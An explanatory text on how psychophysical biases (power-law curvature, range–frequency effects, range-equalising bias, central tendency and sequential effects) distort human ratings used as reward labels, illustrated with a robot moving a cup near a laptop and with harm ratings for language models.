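A rating from 0 to 10 is closer to a *category rating*, in which people sort stimuli into a fixed set of numbers or words, than to a magnitude estimate. The two methods often disagree about the same stimuli. *On the psychophysical law* (Stevens, 1957), which draws on studies of a dozen perceptual dimensions, reports that category ratings level off when plotted against magnitude estimates on dimensions such as loudness and heaviness. Each upper category therefore covers a wider range of estimated magnitudes than each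 lower one. This curvature is not typical of dimensions such as pitch and position, where people judge which stimulus it is or where it is rather than how much of it there is.

For loudness, Marks found a median exponent of 0.54 in experiments that asked for ratios, and 0.27 in those that asked for categories or equal intervals. Since I^0.27 is the square root of I^0.54, category ratings grow roughly as the square root of magnitude estimates. Sounds that people estimate at 1, 4 and 9 would be about evenly spaced on a category scale.

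Stevens considered category ratings biased, and Weber's law suggests how such a bias could arise. People can tell weak stimuli apart more easily than strong ones, so they may spread weak stimuli over more categories than an equally wide range of strong stimuli. Zhou and colleagues give a related explanation, though they don't call the effect a bias. They suggest that people sort stimuli into categories by comparing them, and that the perceived distance between two compared stimuli is the number of just-noticeable differences between them. Under Weber's law, that number grows logarithmically with intensity, regardless of how the average internal response changes.

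Marks defends both methods, arguing that magnitude estimates measure how strong a sensation is and category ratings measure how different two sensations are. Someone may judge the loudness of three sounds to be 1, 2 and 3 and still say the two gaps are unequal, because the second sound seems more like the third than like the first.

Fred Attneave, another American psychologist, blamed the way people perceive numbers. The gap between 80 and 90 may feel smaller than the gap between 10 and 20, so people choose numbers that are too large for strong sensations. Researchers who measured the perceived size of numbers found exponents of 0.63 to 0.75, which would inflate the exponents of magnitude estimation by a factor of 1.33 to 1.59. Dividing the loudness exponent of 0.54 by 1.47, a typical factor from this research, gives 0.37, which is closer to 0.27 but still above it.

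### One curve and two unknown functions

Underneath this disagreement lies a problem of measurement. In symbols, the true amount φ leads to a rating y by

y = J(H(φ)),

where H stands for perception and J for the response function. An experimenter who varies φ and records y sees only the combination. Suppose that loudness ratings follow φ^0.54 exactly. All of the following would produce them:

- H(φ) = φ^0.54, and the person reports what she hears in proportion.
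- H(φ) = φ^0.27, and her numbers grow as the square of what she hears.
- H(φ) = ln φ, as Fechner thought, and her numbers grow exponentially, since e^(0.54 ln φ) = φ^0.54.

More ratings of single sounds would not separate how sensation depends on intensity from how responses depend on sensation. DeCarlo and Cross (1990) make this point about Stevens in *Sequential Effects in Magnitude Scaling*. He observed that responses were a power function of intensity, but to conclude that sensation was also a power function of intensity, with the same exponent, he had to assume that responses were proportional to sensation.

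A fitted exponent may reflect more than the senses. In one experiment, eight people adjusted the length of a line to match the loudness of tones. They judged each tone against a single fixed reference in one session and against the previous tone in another. The average exponent was 0.70 with the fixed reference and 0.60 with the changing one, and it fell for seven of the eight people, although their hearing had presumably not changed between sessions. With eight participants, the size of the effect is uncertain, and in a similar experiment on the area of circles the exponent rose instead, from 0.70 to 0.80.

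Other experiments test whether people use numbers at face value. If they do, someone who makes a tone twice as loud and then makes the result three times as loud should end up with the same tone as if they had made the original six times as loud. *What are we estimating when we fit Stevens' power law?* (Bernasconi and Seri, 2016) reports that this prediction has failed wherever researchers have tested it, including for loudness, brightness and the perception of time. But doubling and then tripling tends to give the same result as tripling and then doubling. People's judgments are therefore orderly, but what they call six times as loud is not twice as loud as what they call three times as loud.

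Bernasconi and Seri describe such judgments with a function W for the subjective size of a stated ratio p:

ψ(d₁)/ψ(d₂) = W(p),

where d₁ and d₂ are the two stimuli. If ψ is a power function with exponent b, and W(p) is a constant times p^k, the exponent that an experimenter obtains by Stevens's method is b/k. A value of 0.6 could mean that b is 0.6 and k is 1, or that b is 0.9 and k is 1.5. Pooling people hides further variation, because power functions tend to fit the average of a group better than they fit its members.

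Combining different kinds of measurement can narrow the possibilities. Zhou and colleagues used people's detection thresholds to predict their average ratings of sweetness, saltiness, visual contrast and the loudness of two kinds of sound, and the predictions were close. But they assumed that ratings reflect the average internal response, which makes J a straight line, and they adjusted three numbers in each prediction to fit the ratings. The close fit is therefore some evidence that J is straight, but not a strict test.

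Something similar holds for a more abstract property, the strength of the correlation in a scatterplot. In *The nature of correlation perception in scatterplots*, magnitude estimates followed a logarithmic curve almost identical to the one derived from people's ability to tell two scatterplots apart. People don't assign numbers when telling plots apart, so this agreement suggests that J added little curvature of its own.

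How much the ambiguity matters depends on the feature. An engineer can measure the distance from a cup to a laptop, so she needs only the combined curve from distance to rating. Harmfulness has no such measure, so the learner should presumably recover people's impression of the harm. In that case J, which turns impressions into ratings, is a distortion to remove, while H, which produces the impressions, is part of what is being measured. For such features, ratings of single items cannot reveal the distortion.

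### Judging "ratios" and "differences"

Judgments of pairs can reveal more if the experimenter varies both members of the pair. Suppose one group of people judges how many times heavier one weight is than another, and a second group judges how much heavier it is. If every comparison uses the same second weight, ratios and differences rise and fall together, so the two groups will rank the pairs the same way whichever operation they use. A *factorial design* avoids this by pairing every weight with every other. If one group then judges ratios and the other judges differences, their rankings should differ, because 4/1 is greater than 7/3 while 4 − 1 is less than 7 − 3. A response function can stretch the numbers without changing their order, so the order shows which operation people use.

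Birnbaum (1980), in *Comparison of Two Theories of "Ratio" and "Difference" Judgments*, applied this test to nine experiments. People had compared pairs of weights by heaviness, tones by loudness or pitch, grey papers and dot patterns by darkness, adjectives by likeableness, and American cities by how far east or west they lie. In every experiment, they ranked the pairs in nearly the same order whether they were asked to judge "ratios" or "differences", so they seem to have used the same operation for both.

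The most natural defence of the two-operation model is that a curved response function hides the ratios. Birnbaum tested this by using a power function as the response function. With an exponent of 1.47, the value from research on numbers, the two-operation model fitted worse than the one-operation model in all nine experiments. It did better with exponents above 3, but its predictions then hardly differ from those of subtraction, and such exponents conflict with separate measurements of how people perceive numbers.

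It takes a further argument to show that the single operation is subtraction rather than division. The psychologist Warren Torgerson argued in 1961 that nobody could determine which it is if people perceive only one relation between stimuli. But when experimenters asked people to compare two *differences*, by ratio and by subtraction, the two rankings differed in the expected way. Those judgments are consistent with the others if the basic comparison is a difference. The argument assumes that a stimulus has the same subjective value in every task, and someone who rejects this assumption can still defend ratios.

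The city judgments show that people asked for ratios can report differences instead. A place on a map has no natural zero of "easterliness", so a ratio between two cities makes no sense, yet people gave such ratios readily. The instructions offered examples in which 100 meant "equal", 800 meant "eight times" and 12.5 meant "one eighth". People could pick 800 for the largest eastward distance, 12.5 for the same distance westward, and 100 for no distance. These evenly spaced differences thus become 12.5, 100 and 800, each eight times the one before. J is therefore roughly exponential, partly because of the examples.

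In *Weight of Evidence Supports One Operation for "Ratios" and "Differences" of Heaviness*, Mellers, Davis and Birnbaum (1984) deliberately varied the examples they gave participants. Twenty-four people repeatedly lifted all 64 pairs of eight weights between 20 and 290 grams. For 21 of them, judging "ratios" and judging "differences" produced essentially the same ranking of the pairs. One of the other three explained that he had numbered the weights from 1 to 8 and done the arithmetic. The examples did not change the rankings, but they changed the numbers considerably. For the heaviest weight against the lightest, the average "ratio" was 11 when the examples went up to 4 times, 8.3 when they went up to 8 times, and 25 when they went up to 32 times. The physical ratio was 14.5.

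An earlier experiment with the same weights had produced two separate rankings. Its researchers had given each group of people a different standard for the ratios, and Mellers and colleagues attribute the result to differences between the groups' response functions. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not reproduce the earlier ranking either when they ran groups with separate standards and similar examples, so part of the conflict remains unexplained.

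Line length is an exception. Other researchers found that people use both operations, subtraction and division, when they judge it. Birnbaum suggests this is because a length is already a difference between two points and has a true zero. The same reasoning would apply to the distance between a cup and a laptop, though probably not to how verbose or harmful a text is.

Both sides of this debate agree that J is straighter for category ratings than for magnitude estimates. Asking for ratings from 0 to 10 is therefore likely to get developers closer to perceived magnitude than asking "how many times more harmful?" But the exact shape of J depends on the procedure.

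Difference judgments can also help to estimate how a rater's numbers relate to the differences she perceives. Suppose she judges message B to be 1 unit more harmful than A, C to be 1 unit more harmful than B, and C to be 4 units more harmful than A. If she compares messages by subtracting the harm she perceives in one from the harm she perceives in the other, the two small differences should add up to the large one. Her answers don't, since 1 and 1 make 2 rather than 4, but their square roots (1, 1 and 2) do. Her numbers therefore appear to grow as the square of the perceived difference, which separate ratings of the three messages could not have shown.

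### Two paths

Labels that rank every state correctly can still favor the wrong path when they are summed, as the earlier example of two routes showed. This can happen even if the labels are a smooth function of the true amount. Suppose again that a robot should take whichever of two paths has the smaller total nearness to the laptop. The rater is perfectly consistent, but her labels are the square root of the true amount, which is about as curved as the relation between category ratings and magnitude estimates.

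| | True nearness | True total | Labels | Total of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 9, 0 | 9 | 3, 0 | 3 |
| Path B | 4, 4 | 8 | 2, 2 | 4 |

Path B is better, but a robot that learns from the labels takes path A. The labels again put every state in the right order, and a learner could predict them perfectly on new states, so testing it against held-out ratings would not reveal the problem.

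Labels that level off understate extreme states, which biases the robot towards one very close pass over a longer stretch at medium distance. Labels that accelerate bias it the other way. If they grew as the square of the true amount, a path through 7 and 0 would total 49 and path B would total 32, so the robot would choose path B even though its true total is higher (8 against 7).

Mild curvature is enough when two paths are close. With labels of φ^β, path A looks better whenever

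9^β < 2 × 4^β,

which is true for every exponent below about 0.85. Krueger's exponent of 0.83 would already reverse the choice, with totals of 6.20 and 6.32. If path B instead passed through 1 and 1, even square-root labels would favour it, by 2 to 3. Curvature thus mostly affects close contests, but a policy in training compares so many paths that it will meet plenty of them.

The same problem arises when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one plan has an even chance of ending at 9 or at 0, while another always ends at 4. The robot should choose the second plan, because its expected nearness is lower (4 rather than 4.5). But the first plan has the lower expected label (1.5 rather than 2), so the robot chooses that one. For the same reason, training a language model to keep its average harm score low would favor one very harmful answer and one harmless answer over two mildly harmful ones.

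### Trading one feature against another

A reward that combines features can go wrong even within a single state. Suppose that the person minds a unit of nearness, N, exactly as much as a unit of tilt of the cup, T, so that the true cost is N + T. The labels for tilt are accurate, but those for nearness are again square roots. The learned cost is then

w√N + T,

with a weight w that the learner fits afterwards. The amount of tilt that the robot will accept to reduce nearness by one small unit is the slope of the first term, w/(2√N). It should always be 1. A weight of 4 makes it 1 at a nearness of 4, but then it is 2 at a nearness of 1 and only 0.67 at a nearness of 9.

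Suppose the robot is at a nearness of 9 and could retreat to 7 by adding 1.5 units of tilt. The retreat is worthwhile because it reduces nearness by 2 units, more than the tilt it adds. But the learned cost counts that reduction as only 4 × (3 − √7), or 1.42 units, so the robot stays where it is. At a nearness of 1, the robot can retreat to 0 for the same 1.5 units of tilt. This retreat is not worthwhile, but the learned cost counts the reduction as 4 units, so the robot retreats. It therefore takes too little care close to the laptop and too much far away. Changing w only moves the point at which the robot makes the right trade-off.

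The weights can be distorted in a similar way. In 1977, Thomas Saaty proposed a method in which people judge how many times as important one consideration is as another, and analysts multiply and add the results to score each option. Mellers and colleagues object that if people compare by subtraction instead, the resulting weights grow exponentially with the importance people feel. Three considerations whose importance feels evenly spaced might then get weights of 1, 2 and 4, or of 1, 3 and 9 if the examples in the instructions covered a wider range. They argue that using the weights in a sum requires evidence that people judge ratios and differences of importance by separate operations.

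### When the curve does no harm

Labels that always rise with the true amount of a feature rank single states correctly, even if their steps are unequal. If a robot only has to choose the best place to put the cup down, or a developer wants the least verbose of ten answers, square-root labels lead to the same choice as true amounts. The choices can differ once the decision involves a second feature or uncertain outcomes. Learners that use only the order of the labels also avoid the problem of unequal steps, but they need another source for the spacing if they have to add up rewards.

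Curvature also does little harm when the developer knows its shape. An engineer can measure the distance in a few dozen states, fit the curve between ratings and true nearness, and convert the remaining labels. If the ratings are square roots, she squares them. But noise makes the conversion less exact. When a label is √φ + ε and the error ε has an average of zero and variance σ², the average of the squared label is

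φ + σ².

If the label errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, squaring the labels adds 0.25 on average to the estimate of φ for every state. She can reduce this bias by averaging repeated labels before squaring them. Squaring also magnifies errors at the upper end of the scale, where the labels compress differences in the true amounts. An error of 0.5 becomes an error of about 1 in φ when the label is 1, but about 3 when the label is 3.

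A feature may matter only when it crosses a threshold. If labels are the square root of true nearness, a rule that forbids nearness above 4 is the same as a rule that forbids labels above 2. An equivalent label limit exists for any curve on which labels rise with nearness. The developer still has to find that limit on the raters' scale, for example by asking them to rate a state that is only just acceptable. If she instead takes the middle of a label range from 0 to 3, she sets the limit at 1.5, which corresponds to a true nearness of 2.25, half of the 4.5 she probably had in mind.

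## How the set of states shown changes a rating

Fitting a curve between ratings and true amounts helps only if the curve stays the same, and it often changes when the rater sees a different set of states. A cup 20 centimetres from a laptop seems far away if most of the other cups are at 5 or 10 centimetres, and close if most are at 50. Collecting more ratings of the same set doesn't remove this bias.

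### Range and rank

In the 1960s the American psychologist Allen Parducci proposed that people compromise between two ways of using a scale. One is to divide the span from the smallest to the largest stimulus into equal parts and give each part its own number. The other is to use every number equally often, so that a rating depends on how many other stimuli lie below. His *range–frequency theory* combines the two. Tripp and Brown (2016), in *Being paid relatively well most of the time*, write it as

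J = wR + (1 − w)F,

where J is the judgment on a scale from 0 to 1. For a stimulus with subjective magnitude S that ranks r-th from the bottom among N stimuli,

R = (S − S_min)/(S_max − S_min) and F = (r − 1)/(N − 1).

The *range value*, R, is the position of the stimulus between the smallest and the largest. The *frequency value*, F, is the share of the other stimuli that rank below it. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is how much the range value counts, and researchers usually find it to be about 0.5.

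Suppose a rater sees five states with intensities 0, 1, 2, 4 and 10. The state with intensity 4 lies 40% of the way up the range, so R is 0.4, and three of the four other states are below it, so F is 0.75. With w at 0.5, J is 0.575, or 5.75 on a scale from 0 to 10. If the five intensities are instead 0, 4, 8, 9 and 10, R is still 0.4, but only one of the other states is below, so F falls to 0.25. The rating drops 2.5 points to 3.25, although the state's intensity and both ends of the range are the same.

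| First set: intensity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0 | 1.75 | 3.5 | 5.75 | 10 |
| **Second set: intensity** | **0** | **4** | **8** | **9** | **10** |
| Rating | 0 | 3.25 | 6.5 | 8.25 | 10 |

Ratings rise fastest where the states are crowded together. In the first set, they rise by 1.75 points per unit of intensity at the bottom and 0.7 at the top, so they level off much as category ratings do when plotted against magnitude estimates. In the second set, they rise faster toward the top. A curve in the ratings can therefore come entirely from the choice of states, and an engineer who measures the curve on one set can't safely use it to convert ratings from another.

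Showing the same stimulus repeatedly has a similar effect. Parducci gave an example with squares of five sizes, in which a person sees the smallest size 10 times, the next sizes 7 and 4 times, and the two largest twice each. Someone who used five rating categories equally often would give each rating five times. The ten showings of the smallest size would use up all the 1s and 2s, and the third size would average 4.25. If the sizes look evenly spaced, the third size would get a 3 under the range principle, so an equal compromise between the two ratings is about 3.6. By the same logic, filling a dataset with near-copies of one mild state would raise the ratings of everything more intense.

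### Payments and salaries

Tripp and Brown tested the theory with 40 students who turned over cards and rated from 1 to 7 how satisfied they were with the credits on each one. Everyone received 69 payments that averaged 14 credits. One group's payments were mostly near the top of their range, with a few much lower, and the other group's were mostly near the bottom, with a few much higher. The average rating was 4.49 in the first group and 3.77 in the second. The two groups should have been equally satisfied if people judged each payment only by its distance from the average, or only by its rank.

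The theory explains the gap because frequency values always average one half, while range values average higher when most payments are near the top. Of the 37 people whose data the researchers analysed, the compromise best fitted the ratings of 21, the range principle alone those of eight, and rank alone those of the other eight. A single value of w would therefore correct some raters' scores and distort others'. Tripp and Brown also cite earlier studies, including one on the sweetness of drinks, in which neither range nor rank alone could explain the ratings.

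Rank and range are easier to separate when an experimenter changes one and holds the other fixed. Birnbaum and Rouvere (2023) did this in *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* to compare six theories. Participants read a list of salaries paid to people doing the same job and rated, from 1 to 7, how happy they would be with each.

In the first experiment, each list had 22 salaries between $40,000 and $52,000, seven of which appeared in both lists. The researchers bunched the rest in different places, so that $46,000 was ninth from the bottom in one list and fourteenth in the other. With w at 0.5, range–frequency theory predicts a rating for $46,000 of 3.6 in the first list and 4.4 in the second. The theory also predicts that the two lists' rating curves cross twice, at $44,000 and $48,000.

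They did cross twice, near those points, and people rated $46,000 higher in the list where it ranked higher. That list also had the higher average salary, so anyone who compared $46,000 with the average should have rated it lower there.

In the second experiment, the ranks of 13 salaries stayed fixed while the lowest was set to $26,000 or $40,000 and the highest to $52,000 or $70,000. The $46,000 salary always ranked in the middle. Range–frequency theory predicts a rating of 4.8 for it when the list runs from $26,000 to $52,000, and 3.1 when it runs from $40,000 to $70,000. Changing either end shifted the ratings of all 13 salaries in the predicted direction, but by less than predicted.

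| Theory | What a rating depends on | Explains the double crossing? | Explains the effect of the ends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation level | Distance from an average of present and past stimuli | No | No |
| Correlation–regression | Distance from the mean, in standard deviations | No | Broadly |
| Inferred distribution | Rank in a bell curve guessed from the mean and the ends | No | Broadly |
| Ensemble | Position between the mean and the end on the same side | No | Partly |
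| Decision by sampling | Rank among remembered examples | Yes | No |
| Range–frequency | Rank and position between the two ends | Yes | Yes |

The main weakness is in the first experiment, where Birnbaum and Rouvere excluded 104 of 325 participants for unusual answer patterns, 64 from one list and 40 from the other. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Many of these people had given every salary the same rating. Some wrote that nobody could live on such pay, others that all of it was unbelievably high, and a few objected to unequal pay as such. Satisfaction with pay is also an evaluative judgment, but Birnbaum had earlier found a similar double crossing when people judged the size of plain numbers.

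The excluded answers also suggest that raters bring their own comparison set, which the simple formula leaves out. In an older study, children of about 10 put middle age at 36 on average, students put it at 41 and people in their seventies at 49. In the salary data, Birnbaum and Rouvere estimated which salaries each income group would have rated 1 and 7. For full-time workers earning under $40,000, the estimates were about $27,000 and $58,000, and for those earning $85,000 or more, $39,000 and $69,000. These estimates extend beyond the salaries people rated and depend on an assumed shape for the distribution. Still, average ratings in the first experiment ran only from 1.6 to 5.6, when the formula predicts 1 to 7. People seem to have kept the ends of the scale for salaries that weren't on the list, which a comparison set of their own would explain.

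### Stretching the scale to fit the set

The psychologist E. C. Poulton studied the range part of this effect as a source of error in experiments. *Range-equalising bias* is the tendency to spread ratings over the whole scale, however narrow the range of items shown. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023) measured this bias in the standard test for artificial voices, in which listeners rate recordings from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good").

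In one study, researchers started with existing ratings for 187 sources of speech, mostly synthesis systems from more than a decade of competitions, with some natural recordings. They then ran new tests with only the best 93, 46, 23 and 11 of these. None of the top 11 had received any 1s in the original test. When listeners heard only these 11, they gave many 1s, and the worst-ranked system's rating fell by 1.28 points. The largest drops in the other tests were between 0.89 and 1.11 points. The largest rise for any system was 0.15 points.

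Part of the largest drop may have another cause. Cooper and Yamagishi suspect that the original test overrated the system whose rating fell most, and different people took the new tests. But random error in the original averages is too small to explain the drop. Each system had 304 ratings, so if single ratings had a standard deviation of about 1, the standard error of each average was about 0.06.

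Listeners only partly stretched their ratings to fill the scale. Even in the smallest test, where they had never heard the poor systems, they chose high scores more often than low ones, so they kept some sense of absolute quality. In both the speech and salary results, the set changed the ratings considerably, but other experience limited the change.

A narrow set can also make it easier to detect differences between similar items. Among the 55 pairs of the top 11 systems, the original test found two statistically significant differences, and a test of those 11 alone found 25. The second test had slightly more ratings per system, 384 instead of 304, but that can account for little of the improvement. Listeners who use the whole scale for 11 good voices can express differences that they would otherwise squeeze between 4 and 5. The earlier calculation, in which halving the spread of the pictures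 quadrupled the number of labels needed, assumed that raters do not stretch their scale in this way. If they do, the number of labels grows less than fourfold, at least when the errors arise in choosing a number. Stretching the scale does not help with errors of perception, because it enlarges them along with the differences.

The range of stimuli also affects magnitude estimation, even though raters have no fixed scale to fill. For example, a rater's largest number might always be 10 times her smallest. If the strongest tone is 100 times as intense as the weakest, her exponent in Stevens's power law is log 10/log 100, or 0.5. If it is only 10 times as intense, her exponent is 1, although her hearing has not changed. Real effects may be smaller. *Bias effects on magnitude and ratio estimation power function exponents* (Fagot and Pokorny, 1989) reports, in its review of earlier work, that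 the range systematically affects the exponents for loudness and distance, with or without a fixed standard for comparison.

In Fagot and Pokorny's own experiment, twelve people judged nine weights and nine tones. The researchers then fitted exponents separately to the lower and upper parts of each set. The exponent depended on the part, even though the parts covered equal ranges and everyone had judged the full set. Part of the difference in exponent between a narrow set and a wide one may therefore come from the different intensities they cover, rather than from people stretching their numbers.

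### Is 9 larger than 221?

If each person sees only one state, the other states can't affect the rating, but ratings from different people may not be comparable. Birnbaum warned of this problem in 1999. He asked one group to rate how large 9 is and another to rate how large 221 is, from 1 ("very very small") to 10 ("very very large"). The average rating was higher for 9. Birnbaum's explanation was that people compare each number with a different set, so 9 seems large among single digits and 221 seems small among three-digit numbers.

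Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, repeated the experiment and again found a higher average rating for 9 (6.10) than for 221 (4.51). When they replaced the numbered scale with an unnumbered slider, the order reversed, with averages of 2.61 for 9 and 3.79 for 221. It also reversed on a scale from 1 to 1,000, where 9 averaged 29 and 221 averaged 218.

Many people apparently compared the number they were rating with the numbers on the response scale. Just over half of those who rated 9 on the 1–10 scale answered "9", and a similar share of those who rated 221 on the 1–1,000 scale answered "221". The instruction "where 1 = very very small" encourages this. On a scale that stops at 10, it inflates the rating of 9 but cannot do the same for 221. The famous result is therefore an artefact of the scale and its instructions.

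Other evidence still supports Birnbaum's general warning. Using the slider, Leong and colleagues found that separate groups rated 9 larger than 009 (2.43 versus 1.94) and −2 larger than 2 (2.37 versus 1.58). Leading zeros suggest a set of three-digit numbers, and a minus sign brings negative numbers into the comparison. The first difference is small and statistically weak, while the second is stronger. Neither could come from confusing the number with the scale. But 9 and 221 did not bring to mind sets different enough to reverse their order, although researchers had long assumed they did. Intuition is therefore a poor guide to when such a reversal will occur.

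When raters see one state at a time, they have to choose what to compare it with. This matters most when the states are of different kinds. Raters may judge an insult against other insults and a request about weapons against other such requests. If they do, a rating of 7 for both would not mean that the two are equally harmful.

### When judgments move towards the mean

In all these experiments except the artefact, a state seems smaller when the others are larger, which psychologists call *contrast*. But people who estimate a physical quantity often make the opposite error. *Modeling Imprecision in Perception, Valuation and Choice* (Woodford, 2019) describes a 1909 study in which Harry Hollingworth demonstrated a distance with an arm movement and the participant then reproduced it. The distances ran from 10 to 70 millimetres in one session, 30 to 150 in another, and 70 to 250 in a third.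 In each session, the participant made the short distances too long and the long ones too short.

People reproduced the same 70-millimetre movement too short in the first session, where it was the longest, and too long in the third, where it was the shortest. Hollingworth called this pull towards the middle of the range the *central tendency of judgment*. It also appears when people estimate how many items are in a display, and the point where overestimates turn into underestimates moves with the range of numbers shown. On a rating scale, by contrast, the 70-millimetre movement would have been near the top in the first session and near the bottom in the third.

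The pull can be a sensible response to noise. Suppose that a rater's impression x of a distance s has a noise variance of σ_x², and that the distances in the set have a mean of s̄ and a variance of σ_s². If both are normally distributed, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is

ŝ = kx + (1 − k)s̄, with k = σ_s²/(σ_s² + σ_x²).

An estimate that gives weight k to a noisy impression and 1 − k to the set's mean, s̄, has an average error of (1 − k)(s̄ − s) for a state at distance s, which points towards the mean. If distances average 20 centimetres with a standard deviation of 6, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3, k is 36/(36 + 9), or 0.8. A cup at 30 centimetres is then estimated at 28 on average. In a set that averages 40 centimetres with the same spread, it is estimated at 32. These estimates are biased, but their expected squared error over the whole set is 7.2,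 compared with 9 for the raw impressions.

This formula predicts a stronger pull when impressions are noisier or the set is narrower. *The Bayesian brain*, a chapter of a neuroscience textbook, reports studies that agree with the prediction about noise. The pull is stronger when a stimulus is shown more briefly, when the judgment is delayed, and when magnitudes are large, which people perceive less precisely.

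A single rating can involve both effects, even though they look contradictory. Suppose that a rater's impression of every distance moves towards the mean by the formula above, and that she then places these impressions on a scale by range–frequency theory. On average, the pull towards the mean shrinks the gap between any two impressions by the same factor, k. The numerator and denominator of R shrink equally, so R stays the same, as do the ranks. Her ratings therefore show the usual contrast but not the pull. The pull would show up if she estimated the distances in centimetres, which have a meaning outside the set.

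This explanation covers many cases, but contrast can also occur when the scale is fixed and the question has a correct answer. In *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency*, Ren, Wang and Zhang (2018) showed 64 students hundreds of displays of black and white dots. They asked half of the students what percentage of the dots were black and the other half what percentage were white. One group saw percentages spread evenly from 1 to 99. In another group, half of the displays had 10% or less, and in a third, half had 90% or more. The group that saw mostly small percentages gave higher estimates overall. This is the opposite of the simple Bayesian prediction, in which a pull towards the common values would lower that group's estimates. The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only 16 people.

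More complicated Bayesian models can push estimates away from common values. For an observer who minimises squared error, an approximation in *The Bayesian brain* gives the average error as

b(s) ≈ V(s) · (log p(s))′ + V′(s),

where V(s) is the variance of the perceptual noise at s, p(s) is how common s is, and the primes mark slopes. The first term points towards more common values and the second towards values that people perceive less precisely. Suppose that small distances are the most common, with p proportional to 1/s, and that noise has a standard deviation of 10% of the distance. V is then 0.01s², the first term is −0.01s and the second is 0.02s. Estimates come out 1% too long, away from the common small values, which is only 0.3 centimetres at a distance of 30.

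That still doesn't explain why the students' estimates changed between groups as they did. If p is all that changes between sets, the first term moves estimates towards whatever has become more common. Contrast between sets requires either that perception adapts or that the rater judges against a reference point that moves with the set. Ren and colleagues found signs of such adaptation from one trial to the next, along with effects of the display just before. They interpret the overall pattern as *efficient coding*, in which the brain uses its limited precision for the differences that matter in the current surroundings.

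A developer therefore cannot predict the direction of the error from the type of question alone. Contrast is more likely for ratings from "low" to "high", and a pull towards the mean is common when people reproduce or estimate a quantity, but the percentage task is an exception.

### What changes as a policy improves

In reward learning, people often rate behaviour in rounds, with a new round each time the policy improves. If training works, each round contains a different set of states. Suppose that raters judge nearness to the laptop on a scale from 0 to 10 and follow range–frequency theory, with w at 0.5 and no memory of earlier rounds.

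| Early batch: true nearness | 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0 | 3.1 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| **Late batch: true nearness** | **0** | **1** | **2** | **3** | **5** |
| Rating | 0 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 6.75 | 10 |

The robot improved a great deal, with average nearness falling from 6.2 to 2.2. But the average rating fell only from 5.1 to 4.7, so a developer watching the ratings would see almost no progress. A nearness of 5 gets a rating of 3.1 in the early batch and 10 in the late one.

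Pooling the batches is worse than having a curved response function, because it distorts the order of the states as well as their spacing. A nearness of 3 in the late batch has a higher rating than a nearness of 6 in the early one. A flexible reward model that fitted these labels closely would give 6 a higher reward than 3 and send the robot back towards the laptop. The order within each batch is still correct, so a learner that compared ratings only within batches would avoid the reversal, but it would need another way to connect the batches, such as states that appear in both.

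Real raters probably drift less than this, because they remember earlier batches and have some absolute standard. The salary and speech experiments both found such limits on drift. Neither experiment involved a policy in training, so we can't infer from them how large the drift is in reward learning.

In speech synthesis, older systems seem to get lower ratings as newer ones improve. Cooper and Yamagishi describe a test in which listeners rated three systems from a 2013 competition alongside four modern ones. The older systems scored a full point lower than they had originally. Their order stayed the same, but a difference between two of them was no longer statistically significant. Published scores for another system, Tacotron 2, also fell, from 4.53 in 2018 to 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. Those three tests used different listeners, sentences and versions of the system, so the decline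 is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if listeners had come to compare the system with better voices.

Raters who estimate a physical quantity could drift in the opposite direction. In the earlier example, the estimate for a cup at 30 centimetres was 28 when the set averaged 20, and 32 when it averaged 40. As the robot learned to keep its distance, raters would overestimate the distance of the few cups still close, and the reward model would learn to treat these positions as safer than they are.

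The same problem can arise without training, whenever a developer changes how states are selected. Prompts chosen because they are hard to classify cover a narrower range of harm than a random batch, but raters may still spread their ratings across the whole scale. Including a few fixed examples in every batch helps reveal this shift but doesn't fully prevent it. In listening tests that Cooper and Yamagishi cite, scores changed with the proportion of good and bad recordings even though the reference examples stayed the same.

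## How earlier items and anchors shift a rating

Two people can rate the same states differently because they see them in a different order. A rater who has just given one cup position an 8 may rate the next position differently from a rater who has just given one a 2. The previous state may change how the current one looks to her, much as a grey card looks paler after a black one. Her previous answer may also move the next one towards it, regardless of the state. A number or example that the interface shows before she judges, such as a slider that starts in the middle, may shift her rating too. Psychologists call a shift away from an earlier item or answer *contrast* and a shift towards one *assimilation*.

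### Separating the previous item from the previous answer

High answers usually follow items with a lot of the property, so it is hard to tell the influence of an item from the influence of the answer to it. In 1977 the psychologists Jesteadt, Luce and Green proposed a regression that estimates both at once:

R_t = β₀ + β₁S_t + β₂R_{t−1} + β₃S_{t−1} + ε.

R_t is the current rating, S_t is the amount of the property in the current item, and t − 1 marks the previous trial. A positive β₂ means the current rating shifts toward the previous rating (assimilation), and a negative β₃ means it shifts away from the amount of the property in the previous item (contrast).

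The method needs a measure of S that does not come from the answer. Matthews and Stewart (2009), in *Psychophysics and the judgment of price*, asked people to guess what chairs and shoes cost, and used the shops' real prices as S. Huang, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, asked female students to rate men's faces from 1 to 8, and used the average rating from another group as S. Pombo and colleagues used each person's own rating of the same item in an earlier round.

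Pombo and colleagues ran their experiment with four sets of items and recruited about 50 people for each. Two sets were the varied photographs and the ellipses from their work on repeated ratings. The other two were photographs of sunsets and pictures from a fashion shoot in which one model in one outfit changed her pose slightly. Each person rated 75 items in a random order, then rated them all twice more, once in the same order and once in a new one.

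| What people judged | Shift per unit of the previous answer | Shift per unit of the previous item's value |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty of varied photographs | 0.02 (not detectable) | 0.02 (not detectable) |
| Beauty of sunsets | 0.12 | −0.02 (not detectable) |
| Beauty of fashion pictures | 0.18 | −0.03 |
| How squashed an ellipse is | 0.22 | −0.09 |
| Attractiveness of faces | 0.21 | −0.23 |
| Price of shoes | 0.16 | −0.05 |

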